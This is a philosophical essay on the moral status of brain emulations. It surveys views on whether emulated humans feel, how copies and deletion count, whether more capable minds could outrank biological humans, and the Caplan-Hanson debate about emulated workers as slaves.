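Someone might grant that emulations feel and still think they lack something important. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown argues that debates about artificial minds neglect the body. What a being can do shapes what it wants and values, so mental abilities alone do not determine what others owe it. One of his examples is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who is in love with hundreds of people at once and cannot make her human partner understand how.

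McKeown borrows a list of four kinds of embodiment from Ron Chrisley. The first is running on some physical thing, which every working system does. The second is being a single coherent object, the third is sharing features with an organism's body, and the fourth is being alive. An emulated clerk whose program is spread across several data centres has a body only in the first sense. An emulated surgeon who controls a robot with arms and a face comes closer to having one in the third sense.

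None of this means that the clerk matters less than the surgeon. McKeown holds that having a mind gives a being moral status, and he warns against assuming that a being has nothing morally important about it just because humans cannot understand its preferences. A different body does change what would be bad for the clerk. She cannot starve, but she remembers having hands and a sense of balance, and might suffer badly in a virtual world that supplied neither.

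Others think that being human matters in itself. Newborn babies and people in comas cannot reason, yet nearly everyone thinks they have full moral status. The philosopher Matthew Liao, whom McKeown quotes, says they have rights because they belong to a kind of being that typically has the relevant attributes. An emulation has no genes or living cells, so a biologist might not count her as human. But Liao's explanation extends rights to individuals who lack the usual abilities without taking rights away from anyone who has them.

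A stricter view would reserve full moral status for members of the human species. On this view, a woman could wake from her scan with her memories, affections and fear of pain intact, yet matter less than she had the day before. A defender might say that she died in the scan and a different person woke up, but would still have to explain why the new person matters less when she can think and suffer just as much. Loyalty to one's own species is easier to defend as a special duty, like a parent's duty to her child, because a parent can favour her child and still accept that other children have equal moral status.

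### No status, lower status and unknown status

Suppose an operator puts an emulated clerk through an hour of what appears to be severe pain. If she has *no* moral status, he has not wronged her. If she has *lower* status, he has wronged her, but less than he would have wronged a biological clerk in the same pain. If her status is *unknown*, he may have done something as bad as torturing a human being, or he may have harmed no one.

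Biological naturalism implies that an emulated human has no moral status. The claim that she has some status, but less than a biological human, is hard to defend. People usually give a mouse less weight than a human because its mind is simpler, but an emulation's mind is as complex as her original's. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention the view that moral status has no degrees, and that saving a human is better than saving a bird only because the human has more at stake in staying alive. An emulated clerk would have as much at stake as her original did, except that she would have less to lose if her employer was about to delete her anyway.

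An emulated clerk might have less conscious experience than a biological one. Mogensen describes Bostrom's suggestion that a partly replaced brain could have experience of the same quality but in a smaller quantity. If an emulation had half the quantity of pain, her pain would count half as much. That would be a difference in welfare, not moral status, since each unit of her pain would still matter as much as anyone else's.

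Not everyone ties moral status to feeling. Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open whether a mind that reasons but feels nothing would have any. Iglesias describes a case from Chalmers in which a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", who behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Chalmers reports that most people would let the zombies die. The philosopher John Danaher holds that anything that consistently behaves like a being with moral status should have the same status. On his view, emulations would matter as much as biological humans even if Searle was right about consciousness.

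Nobody can settle these disputes at present, so people who make emulations would have to act without knowing the answer. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which a researcher should assume that an emulated mouse may feel what a real mouse would feel and treat it accordingly, for example by giving it virtual painkillers. The same precaution would protect an emulated human as if she were the original person. According to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg sees a pressing need for modellers to guard against suffering in software.

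This advice is easy to follow when precautions are cheap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that emulations can feel, and a test would put a thousand of them through an hour of agony. The expected harm equals a hundred hours of human agony. An operator who could switch off their pain signals for a few dollars would have no excuse for leaving them on.

Precaution is harder to justify when it would let someone die. In another of Chalmers's cases that Iglesias retells, Fred has an unknown disease, and the research that could save him needs the computing power that is running five simulated people. If the research is certain to work and the chance that the five are conscious is p, deleting them would cause 5p expected deaths and prevent one. Judged by expected deaths alone, the researchers should delete them if p is below 20 percent and spare them if it is above. Treating the five exactly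 like biological humans would mean sparing them and letting Fred die even if p were 1 percent. But if the researchers could store the five on disk, they could pause them, cure Fred and then restart them.

No one can calculate p, but the arguments on each side are too evenly matched to justify confidence that it is below a few percent, and a few percent is enough to justify cheap protections for a workforce of billions. Iglesias fears that taking digital minds seriously would oblige humanity to hand over its resources to software with stronger claims than humans have. A rule against causing them pain would not require that, nor would it require giving votes to people who can copy themselves.

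Being unsure of emulations' moral status also calls for different behaviour than knowing that it is lower. If we knew that emulations mattered half as much as biological humans, there would be nothing more to learn about their status. If there is an even chance that they matter just as much, employers have reason to pay for research on consciousness, choose carefully between brain-like and ordinary hardware, and avoid creating billions of workers before they know more.

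### Deleting one copy of many

Aaronson thinks that killing an emulation might be less serious than killing a biological human if the emulation has a backup. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, especially when they are valuable, took a long time to create and would be hard to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulation would therefore be murder. If other copies exist, the deleted one can be restored, so deleting it is at worst like damaging property. He also says that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program seems "at most like assault", in a passage that the newsletter Exolymph (2016) quotes and disputes.

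Under Aaronson's rule, killing someone is less bad if others can bring them back. The rule does not place emulations below humans, because it would also apply to biological humans if doctors could restore dead patients from backups. Biological brains may be impossible to back up, however. Aaronson explores the possibility that human choices depend on microscopic quantum details, which no scanner could copy.

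Aaronson likes that people can apply his rule without knowing whether emulations are conscious. But the rule leaves out much of what makes killing and cruelty wrong. He would punish the deletion of an emulation's last copy as murder because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience, whereas most people think a murder victim loses something too. The rule also gives almost no reason not to torture an emulation for an hour and then restore her from a backup, because only an hour of memories would be lost.

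Backups also go out of date. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently stops a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup has only a "partial death", losing her memories since the backup. At the typical speed in Hanson's scenario, a backup from last week would be missing nineteen years of her experience. If she had married and changed careers in that time, the restored emulation would have done neither.

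### A thousand copies of Alice

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether identical copies add any moral weight. He imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Programmers can scan her brain and emulate the rest of her life many times over, or they can emulate the lives of many different patients once each. All the copies of Alice live in identical virtual worlds with identical inputs, so their lives never differ, and no copy knows about the others. Kent assumes that emulations are conscious and that their lives are good.

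If every life adds the same value, a thousand Alices are worth as much as a thousand different people. Kent describes two views that reject this: *replication futility*, on which running Alice's life again adds nothing, and *replication inferiority*, on which it adds less than running someone else's. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. Part of the reason may be fairness, since Alice would get every life and the other patients none.

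Suppose that a fault puts a thousand identical Alices through what each experiences as an hour of severe pain, and that their operator later deletes 999 of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that experienced duration is what matters morally. If so, a fault lasting an hour by the clock would count as about six weeks of pain for each Alice if she ran at a thousand times human speed. The table's figures for replication inferiority assume that each further copy counts one percent less than the one before.

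| View | Pain that counts | Deleting 999 copies | Does it lower status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate non-discrimination, if emulations feel | 1,000 hours | May end 999 lives | No |
| Biological naturalism | None | Harms no copy | Yes, to nothing |
| Integrated information theory, on ordinary chips | Almost none | Harms almost nobody | Yes, almost to nothing |
| Aaronson's rule | Gives no figure | At worst like property damage | No, it changes the harm of deletion |
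| Replication futility, with one shared experience | 1 hour | Ends no one's experience | No, it changes how many people there are |
| Replication futility, with separate experiences | 1 hour | Loses nothing of value | Yes |
| Replication inferiority | About 100 hours | Loses about 99 percent of the value | Yes, for the extra copies |

The two versions of futility give the same totals for different reasons. Kent describes a view on which a thousand identical computations produce only one set of experiences. It is hard to say when there are two computations rather than one, because someone could mentally divide every wire in a computer in half and call the result two computers. If this view is right, only one Alice is in pain, and she matters as much as anyone. On the other version, a thousand separate Alices are in pain, but 999 of them make no difference to the total. This version lowers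 their moral status, since each would matter less merely because someone in another building felt the same thing.

If a doctor stopped the pain in 999 of the copies, both versions imply that the amount of pain that counts would stay the same, because one copy would still be suffering. This is strange but consistent if all the copies share one experience. But if they are separate people, that version implies that relieving 999 of them does not reduce the pain in the world at all, which is a strong reason to reject it.

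Kent finds some support for futility in Derek Parfit's view that splitting into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though the two lives together would last twice as long. But Parfit was asking how good splitting would be for the person who splits. Even if he was right about that, the pain of both resulting people could still count in full.

Copies of an emulated worker would rarely stay identical. Two copies of an accountant would begin to differ as soon as they opened different files. Kent argues that tiny differences should not matter much, so if an identical copy adds nothing, a copy that briefly sees one dot in a slightly different shade adds almost nothing. Copies that spent an hour on nearly the same task might then together count for little more than one person. Copies that had lived apart for twenty years would have very different memories and friends, so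 they would be much harder to dismiss as repetitions.

Applying this idea requires a measure of how similar two lives are, and Kent doesn't have one. He urges caution about applying such measures to living humans, because people could use them to dehumanise groups they dislike, and he suggests that any sensible measure would rate any two people alive today as entirely different. An employer with a million tired copies of the same accountant would have a financial reason to choose a measure that rated them all as alike.

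## Whether biological humans would be wronged by losing rank or moral status

If moral status depends on what a mind is like, a faithful emulation has the same status as the original person. But emulated minds might become far more capable than anyone alive today. Some philosophers think such minds could matter more than ordinary people, and that morality might then allow the emulations to put ordinary people second. If that were true, biological humans would lose much more than esteem, because they would have no valid complaint that the emulations were treating them unjustly.

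### Thresholds and grades

On a *graded* account, moral status rises with some capacity, such as the capacity to reason. On a *threshold* account, a being needs enough of the capacity, and having more does not raise its status, just as someone who makes no mistakes on a driving test gets the same licence as someone who barely passes.

Allen Buchanan defends a threshold account of moral status in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). The threshold is personhood, which he, like Kant, understands as the capacity to act on reasons and to take part in holding one another accountable. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (Agar, 2012) says Buchanan thinks that improving someone's practical reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

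If Buchanan is right, biological humans would keep their moral status when emulations arrived, because they would still be able to reason and answer for their actions. An emulated judge might reason better than any biological judge, but she would have no stronger right to life. Buchanan worries that enhanced beings might treat ordinary humans badly anyway, which would violate rights that those humans still had.

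Threshold accounts are attractive because nearly everyone believes that people are moral equals, even though they reason unequally well. If status rose with reasoning ability, a brilliant lawyer would matter more than her less clever brother. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014) argues that basing status on rationality threatens the coherence of equal status. He thinks one kind of egalitarianism can survive this challenge, but he ends with a dilemma between two very different ways of dealing with unequal rational capacity.

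A threshold solves the lawyer's case but not a harder one. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) observes that most people would allow a surgeon to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human being. Nobody suggests killing a human whose mental capacities are lower than a chimpanzee's, even to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. A threshold high enough to exclude the chimpanzee also excludes some humans. Being human cannot easily explain the difference either, because a fetus is also human and most people allow abortion in some circumstances. In *Challenges To Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) is sceptical that anyone can answer such challenges. Biological humans might therefore rely on moral equality for protection against more capable minds without being able to explain what justifies it.

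McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If supra-persons, ordinary adults and people with the most severe cognitive limitations all have the same status, then equal status covers a range of capacities more than twice as wide as the gap between ordinary adults and the highest animals. This would be easy to accept if status had nothing to do with mental capacity, but then it would be hard to explain why a person matters more than a mouse.

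### Whether there is a level above ours

Agar thinks a level of moral status above personhood probably exists, and he calls the beings who would reach it "post-persons". He borrows a distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a *strong* threshold changes a being's status, whereas above a *weak* threshold a large improvement might, though a moderate one would not. His example is a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Intermediate students vary a lot, but the school treats them alike unless one improves enough to move up. All human adults might be in the equivalent of the intermediate class.

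Buchanan asks why nobody can describe what would qualify a being for the advanced class. Agar answers that fully understanding a kind of reasoning involves being able to do it. For example, someone who fully understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of its proof with pencil and paper. So if post-persons qualified through a kind of reasoning that humans cannot do, we should expect that humans couldn't describe it.

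Agar recommends deferring to beings who reason better than we do, provided they are sincere. He finds it absurd that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians do. He expects superior minds to recognise a moral status above that of persons. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, he argues, and philosophers already recognise three levels of status within the range of minds we know: none for rocks, some for sentient animals and more for persons. He would be surprised if unlimited further improvement in reasoning never led to a fourth.

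This is weak evidence because only the step from sheep to persons involves better reasoning. Sheep differ from rocks because things can go well or badly for them. Agar is therefore extrapolating from one case. Deference is also riskier when the experts stand to gain. Mathematicians gain nothing by persuading Agar about decimals, whereas post-persons would be deciding what they may take from humans. Sincere and able reasoners have been terribly wrong about their own superiority. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) recounts Aristotle's belief that some people were natural slaves because they lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight.

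Another argument for a higher level of moral status starts from Buchanan's own threshold, accountability for reasons. David DeGrazia, replying in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), grants that Buchanan makes a decent case that dogs are not accountable for reasons. But DeGrazia has also argued that accountability comes in degrees, since people expect a trained dog not to bite guests and a small child not to hit other children. If slight accountability does not make a dog a person, a mind that never gave in to prejudice or temptation might think human accountability too slight to count.

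However, besides behaving well most of the time, human adults can understand a complaint, dispute it, apologise and promise to do better. A wiser being could do all this more reliably, but it could still argue with a human about how it had treated her, and would have to answer her when she was right. That is a good reason to place the threshold where Buchanan does, and to doubt that there is another above it.

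An emulated human would not be a post-person merely because she was an emulation. If she has the same mind after the scan, there is no more reason to think her moral status would rise than that it would fall. Employers might copy only the few hundred most capable humans, but those people do not matter more than their neighbours now. Engineers might then help an emulated accountant concentrate for longer, which would make her better at her job without strengthening her right to life. Only much larger changes would raise Agar's question, and after them she might no longer be recognisable as an emulated human.

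### What higher beings could do to humans

A moral status above personhood might have little effect on humans. McMahan supposes that we may kill one innocent person only when there is no other way to save about a thousand others from murder. He finds it plausible that we could also kill one person to save 900 or 950 supra-persons, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. These differences would matter only in extraordinary emergencies.

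Agar's worse fear is that post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice humans in "supreme opportunities" as well as in emergencies. In a supreme opportunity, sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Researchers may not perform lethal experiments on people to find cures, but most societies allow such experiments on monkeys. Post-persons might likewise be entitled to experiment on humans, who are related to them and so would be useful models of their diseases.

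Whether post-persons would be entitled to experiment on people depends on why researchers may not do so now. One explanation is that people can reason, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. Another is that nothing has higher moral status than people, which would stop being true. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits how we already use beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to develop treatments for people.

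But these examples fit the explanation based on reasoning equally well, since neither carrots nor monkeys can take part in holding others accountable. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where it was right to sacrifice beings who could reason to benefit others who reasoned better. Slave owners claimed that slavery was such a case, but nearly everyone now considers it a crime.

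In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons may be possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Agar argues that humans would probably be worse off overall, just as monkeys are worse off because people exist. Douglas points out that people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never do anything wrong. A fairer comparison would be with monkeys in a world where people always treated them rightly. If morality requires people to make up for the harm they do to animals, those monkeys might not be worse off.

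Even if humans did lose overall, Douglas thinks the gains could justify the loss. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has only animals. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of those people would have fulfilling lives, and it is not clear that adding them would be wrong. Ordinary people who became post-persons would also gain, because sacrificing them would be harder to justify. This may be true, but it offers little to someone who remains an ordinary human and is used in experiments. She could accept that the world is better overall and still wish that nobody had created post-persons, who are entitled to use her this way.

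Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias towards humans, according to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*. Persson argues that there can be no moral objection to post-persons sacrificing humans if they do so only when morality permits it. Agar replies that, like the philosopher John Rawls, he puts the interests of the worst off first, and he expects humans to be the worst off in a world with post-persons. In Hanson's scenario, however, this priority would favour the emulations, because most of them would be poor.

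Uncertainty about moral status does not automatically give emulations priority over biological humans. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* considers a rescuer who can save either a human or a much more intelligent post-human, and who doesn't know whether the post-human has higher status or the same status. Saving the post-human cannot be a mistake in that case, because it matters at least as much as the human. But nobody can be sure that an emulation feels anything, so a rescuer who saved a server running an emulation from a fire instead of a biological human might have let someone die to save a machine with no experiences.

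### Gaining more and counting for more

Emulations could have stronger claims to resources without having higher moral status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that gets more welfare than any human could from the same resources. A *super-patient* has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than a human's equally strong interests.

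Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients in equally severe pain. If the drug would relieve Ann for ten hours and Ben for one, Ann has the stronger claim because she would benefit more. If it would relieve each of them for an hour, but Ann's hour counted as much as ten of Ben's, she would have the stronger claim because of her status. A super-beneficiary is like Ann in the first case, and a super-patient is like her in the second.

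An emulation could be a super-beneficiary if hardware were cheap. Suppose running her at human speed costs $100 a year. For about $100,000, she could run a thousand times faster and experience a thousand years in one calendar year. The same money might keep a biological human comfortable for a year or two, but no amount of money could give the human a thousand years of experience in that time. Even if each year of experience gave the emulation 5 units of welfare and the human 60, the emulation would get 5,000 units from the money and the human at most 120.

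Her years would be just as cheap at human speed. The same $100,000 would still buy a thousand of them, but she would need a thousand calendar years to live them. Speed lets one individual turn a fortune into experience quickly, although Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of going still faster to climb as hardware nears its technical limits. The conclusion depends entirely on the price of running an emulation. If one emulation needed tens of thousands of today's advanced chips, as a recent estimate suggests, a biological human would get far more welfare per dollar.

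Speed gives no reason to think that an emulation is a super-patient, because she has the same thoughts in less clock time. If her operator slowed her down overnight, he would not owe her less during those hours. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, believes that moral status depends on psychological capacities and could exceed the human level. A graded view like his might give an emulation higher status if engineers had greatly expanded her mind. But it would be strange to count speed alone as one of the relevant capacities, since we don't think a person who speaks slowly matters less.

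Shulman and Bostrom list the ease of copying among the paths to becoming a super-beneficiary. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, rightly objects that this confuses one being's claim with the combined claims of many. If a million emulated clerks need electricity, their combined claim may be much stronger than one biological human's, although no single clerk has a stronger claim than that human. Similarly, a city has a stronger claim to a hospital than a village does, but this doesn't mean villagers have lower moral status.

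Being outnumbered could still be disastrous for humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Someone who cared only about total welfare would give the energy to the digital minds, and would let humanity die out if it were no longer useful. Most moral views do not demand this, but even a policy such as an equal basic income could become dangerous if digital minds multiplied quickly, because each person's share could fall below what a human needs to survive.

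Humans and super-beneficiaries could compromise without either side losing much. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. The last division is about 99.99 percent as good for total welfare as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90 percent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Humans could ask for that share without claiming to be superior, by arguing that they need it to live and that giving it to them would barely affect anyone else. People defend spending on the elderly or the disabled in the same way.

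### Envy and lost privilege

Even if biological humans keep their moral status and enough to live on, they might fall in rank, and it is not obvious that this would wrong them.

A biological pianist may be hurt to hear an emulated pianist play better than she does, and experiments on robots and job loss suggest that many people would feel the same. But a person can be hurt without being wronged. In her 1999 essay *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that envy can create obligations, because it is hard to see why wanting what someone else has should require anything of them.

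Biological humans also did nothing to earn their position as the most capable beings on Earth. They hold it because of evolution, and they became used to it because they had no competitors. A duke whose country abolishes titles loses a rank that his family held for centuries, but he has no right to get it back. On this view, humans who lose first place have no right to it either.

These replies rebut a demand to be admired more than anyone else, but they don't show that rank never matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that all persons have equal moral and legal standing from the claim that we have reason to reduce unequal outcomes. Someone who doesn't care that emulations win every prize may still object if they treat her as an inferior.

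### Standing as equals

*Relational equality* is the view that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, as well as to have fair shares of goods. Anderson defends it in the same essay, where she criticises theories that treat equality as compensation for bad luck. She imagines a government board that sends money to people who are ugly or untalented, with letters saying it is sorry that others find them so inadequate. The money might be useful, but the letters would be humiliating. Anderson thinks egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community of equals. Her criticism would apply to a fund that paid biological humans for being worse than emulations at everything, but not to one that kept them from depending on emulations' goodwill.

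T. M. Scanlon argues in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) that people object to inequality for several reasons. A caste system is wrong partly because it marks some people as unfit to be their neighbours' friends, colleagues or leaders. Great differences in wealth can be wrong because they let some people control others' lives. A person could make either complaint without envying anyone else's money.

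Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) focuses on the complaint against being socially inferior to another person. It describes such relations in terms of unequal power, authority and regard, and considers what can make them less objectionable, such as being free to leave or having an equal say over how others use their power. The inferiority must be to someone, so a hurricane's enormous power over a coastal town does not make the townspeople subordinates.

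This could give some of Hanson's listeners a better reason than pride for preferring other AI to emulations. If software with no mind of its own ran the economy, it might be dangerous, but humans would not be living beneath other persons, except perhaps the software's owners. If emulations ran the economy, humans could be just as rich but have an additional complaint. That complaint would depend on how the emulations used their power, and would not arise from their talent alone.

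Stephen Darwall's essay *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) helps to explain why. Giving someone *recognition respect* means taking proper account of the fact that she is a person when deciding what to do. *Appraisal respect* is a favourable judgement of her character or of how well she does something, such as playing tennis. A player can think her opponent has a hopeless backhand and still call the lines honestly and listen when he disputes a point. She owes him recognition respect because he is a person, however badly he plays, but she doesn't owe him admiration, and pretending to admire his backhand might be condescending.

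Esteem for achievement, like appraisal respect, can properly go to some more than to others. If biological humans lose only this esteem, nobody has wronged them, but they have a complaint if they lose recognition respect, even when the emulations are entirely right about their own abilities.

### Emulations who merely excel

Suppose emulations win all the scientific prizes, write the best novels and beat every biological human at chess. They also obey the law, treat biological humans politely and welcome them to their clubs. Biological chess players who lose their titles to emulations have no more reason to complain than a champion who loses to a younger rival.

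Parents and schools might still respond badly. A biological girl learning the violin will never play as well as the emulations whose recordings she hears. She loses little if her teachers value and enjoy her playing, but they do her real harm if they tell her that only the best performances are worth anything. Scanlon argues that a society can give too much importance to particular accomplishments, so that people who lack them feel inferior without good reason. The emulations would not be to blame for this mistake unless they encouraged it, and biological humans could correct much of it themselves.

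It is hard to keep excellence separate from power. If emulations make better judges, ministers and police commissioners, fair competition could give them every public office, even if nobody intends to subordinate biological humans. A patient whose surgeon knows more than she does is still not his subordinate, since she can refuse the operation. Biological citizens would likewise need to be able to challenge officials' decisions, remove officials from office and get explanations they could follow.

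An equal vote might not be enough to give biological humans equal standing with much faster emulations. An emulated parliament running at a thousand times human speed could deliberate for almost three subjective years in one calendar day. A biological citizen with full voting rights could wake to find that it had proposed, debated and amended hundreds of laws overnight, and she would have almost no influence between elections. To correct this, the emulations would have to wait for her before making major decisions, though they would not have to become less intelligent. The delays would frustrate them, because a month of public consultation would last about 83 years at their speed. Maintaining equality between people who live at such different speeds could be very burdensome, and a fair arrangement would probably involve running officials more slowly as well as holding fewer consultations.

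### Emulations who mock, exclude or rule

Hanson imagines emulations laughing at biological humans. A private joke about how slowly they talk would be rude, or perhaps just funny. It would be different if judges, teachers and newspapers treated biological humans as ridiculous, so that a court laughed whenever a biological witness gave evidence. She could accept being the slowest person in the room and still insist that the court had to listen to her.

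Excluding people can also be harmless or insulting. A physicist who is a biological human cannot take part in a seminar held at a thousand times her speed, because it would be over in seconds. The participants would not wrong her by holding it without her. But if emulations could easily run at human speed and still refused to let any biological human into their theatres or political parties, they would be treating biology as a reason to keep people out. She could object to this even if she did not want to attend or join.

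Emulated humans would wrong biological humans most clearly by ruling them. Suppose emulated guardians decide where each biological human lives, whom she marries and how she spends her money. They choose well, so she is healthier and happier than if she had chosen for herself. If welfare is all that matters, she has little to complain about. A relational egalitarian would say that the guardians still wrong her, because she must live as they decide and has no say over their decisions. Their better judgement does not entitle them to command her, though it gives her a reason to ask their advice.

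In all these cases, biological humans would have a genuine complaint about having someone ranked above them, which is neither envy nor nostalgia. This complaint is narrower than the one Hanson heard at his talks, where listeners lamented that they would no longer be on top.

### Why equality cannot defend human supremacy

Anyone who relies on these principles has to extend them to emulations. Courts would then have to listen to an emulated witness whom everyone thinks is a mere program, just as they must listen to a biological witness whom everyone thinks slow. Neither group could bar the other from public office for being biological or emulated. A man who loses a promotion to a woman can demand that she not humiliate him, but he cannot demand that the firm stop promoting women to spare him a female boss.

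A defender of human supremacy could reply that emulations are not persons, so nobody owes them equality. This is a different argument, which depends on what emulations are and whether they feel anything. It also undermines her complaint about rank, because being surpassed by something that is not a person does not put her beneath another person, and the emulations' power over her would be more like a hurricane's. If emulations are persons, the equality that protects her also protects them, so it does not entitle her to rule them, though she may still have good reason to fear what they could do.

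She might instead appeal to loyalty, since people often favour their own communities without thinking that outsiders matter less. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could belong to our communities too. An emulated administrator who has worked in a town for years may be closer to its residents than a biological stranger on the other side of the world. Loyalty might allow a woman to save her brother before a stranger, but this would hold even if her brother were emulated and the stranger biological. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that emulations would be too similar to biological humans for differences between their minds to excuse treating emulations worse.

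McBride (2017) argues that even the best arguments for the equal moral worth of all human beings fail, but that social, legal and political equality need not depend on equal worth. If he is right, biological humans could claim such equality with more capable minds without first proving that they have equal moral worth. Emulated workers could make the same claim against biological humans who doubted their worth.

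Treating people as equals can still involve taking some differences between them into account. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for biological humans with the same abilities. If a biological woman could make a thousand copies of herself before an election, most people would want her and the copies to share one vote, so the same rule would be fair for an emulation. But few people would accept barring the cleverest biological humans from parliament to spare everyone else's pride, so it would be just as unfair to bar emulations for that reason.

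## Emulated workers as slaves or willing servants

If emulated and biological humans are equals, nobody may own either. But owning emulated workers might be very profitable, and in 2016 Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about how many would end up as slaves. They disagreed mostly about economics. Philosophers have a separate dispute about workers who would be glad to serve.

### Caplan's prediction

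Caplan expects that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He assumes that the public would feel little sympathy for them, so no law would stop their owners. The people who made the first emulations would decide which brains to copy and what kind of life each copy would have, and Caplan expects them to choose whatever paid best.

He thinks owners in the past had only one selfish reason to treat slaves better than they might have: they couldn't tell how much each slave was able to do. An owner who killed any slave who produced less than the best tenth would have to kill nine out of ten. If the owner demanded less, the most able slaves could take it easy. So owners often added rewards, such as cash or better treatment, to their threats.

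Copying would let an owner measure how much work he could force an emulated worker to do. He could run a few dozen copies of an accountant, tell them that their lives depended on the results, and see how much they got done. He could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten terrible pain for anything less. If he had measured correctly, he would seldom have to carry out the threat, but the accountants would still spend their working lives afraid of it.

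Caplan also expects owners to choose docile people to copy. On Econlib (2016) he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them submissive. An owner of emulations could instead copy someone who had never been rebellious.

These two parts of the argument describe different workers. An accountant who works as hard as she can whenever someone asks doesn't need threats. Caplan's prediction could therefore come true whether the workers are terrified or contented, but the welfare objection is much stronger if they are terrified.

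### Whether fear produces good work

In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to an earlier version of Caplan's claim. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which owners have combined in different ways. Galley slaves and cotton pickers controlled almost nothing, and overseers used pain to make them work. Domestic slaves and craftsmen often decided how to do their jobs and kept some of what they earned, and a few bought their freedom. Other people owed someone a debt but were otherwise free to choose their work and home.

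Hanson thinks complete control suits simple jobs. Most jobs in his scenario are complex, so employers need workers who use their judgement and don't sabotage anything. He expects debt to serve investors about as well as slavery would in these jobs, since a worker could use her wages to repay the cost of creating her. He concedes that complete control would probably be more efficient for some jobs, and that copies of a single enslaved worker could fill all of those jobs.

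There is some historical evidence for this distinction. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) separates work that needs effort from work that needs care, and uses the costs and benefits of supervision, pain and rewards to explain how owners managed slaves. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, for example, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free.

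Caplan's main reply is that research on motivation has studied workers who can quit. Engineers today would leave if their employers beat them, so the absence of beatings is little evidence about whether beatings would work. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. When Hanson asked who thought torture would make the world's most productive people more productive in the long run, Caplan said he did, if they couldn't quit.

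Caplan is right about the engineers, but the miners who did the unskilled work at Potosí could not simply quit, so that evidence still stands despite his reply. The Soviet bomb project is also a poor test of how well fear motivates people, because spies had supplied American designs and the state rewarded success with money, cars and country houses. But it does show that talented people can do difficult work under threat, which refutes the idea that slavery is possible only in simple jobs.

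A commenter on Econlib described employing a prisoner on day release. The man never dared to disagree, because even a baseless complaint from his employer could have sent him back to his cell, and he got less done than he did later as a free man. This is only one case, but it suggests that fear could make skilled work worse. An emulated engineer who expects to be hurt for reporting bad news may hide a crack in a bridge. Another commenter answered that an owner can offer the same rewards as an ordinary employer and also use threats. That is true, but a slave has less reason to trust that she will get the rewards, since she can neither sue nor leave if her owner breaks his word.

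Emulated workers' speed would make them harder to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, says that an owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time (nearly three years at the typical speed in Hanson's scenario). He compares this to the longest sea voyages of earlier centuries. The owner could appoint emulated managers, but McCluskey expects them to feel sympathy for their staff, as human managers do. However, by Caplan's account, plantation owners picked overseers who lacked sympathy, and an owner of emulations could do the same by finding just one such person to copy.

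### Why poor workers may not be worth owning

Hanson also argues that slavery yields little when free workers earn barely more than it costs to keep them running. The idea comes from the economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), which tries to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Russia had conquered so much land that there were too few people to farm it. Landowners competed for peasants, which raised the peasants' pay and left little profit. The government needed the landowners for its wars, so it gradually took away the peasants' right to move. In a crowded country, by contrast, a worker produces hardly more than she needs to live on. A free worker costs little more than a slave there, so owning people "becomes pointless".

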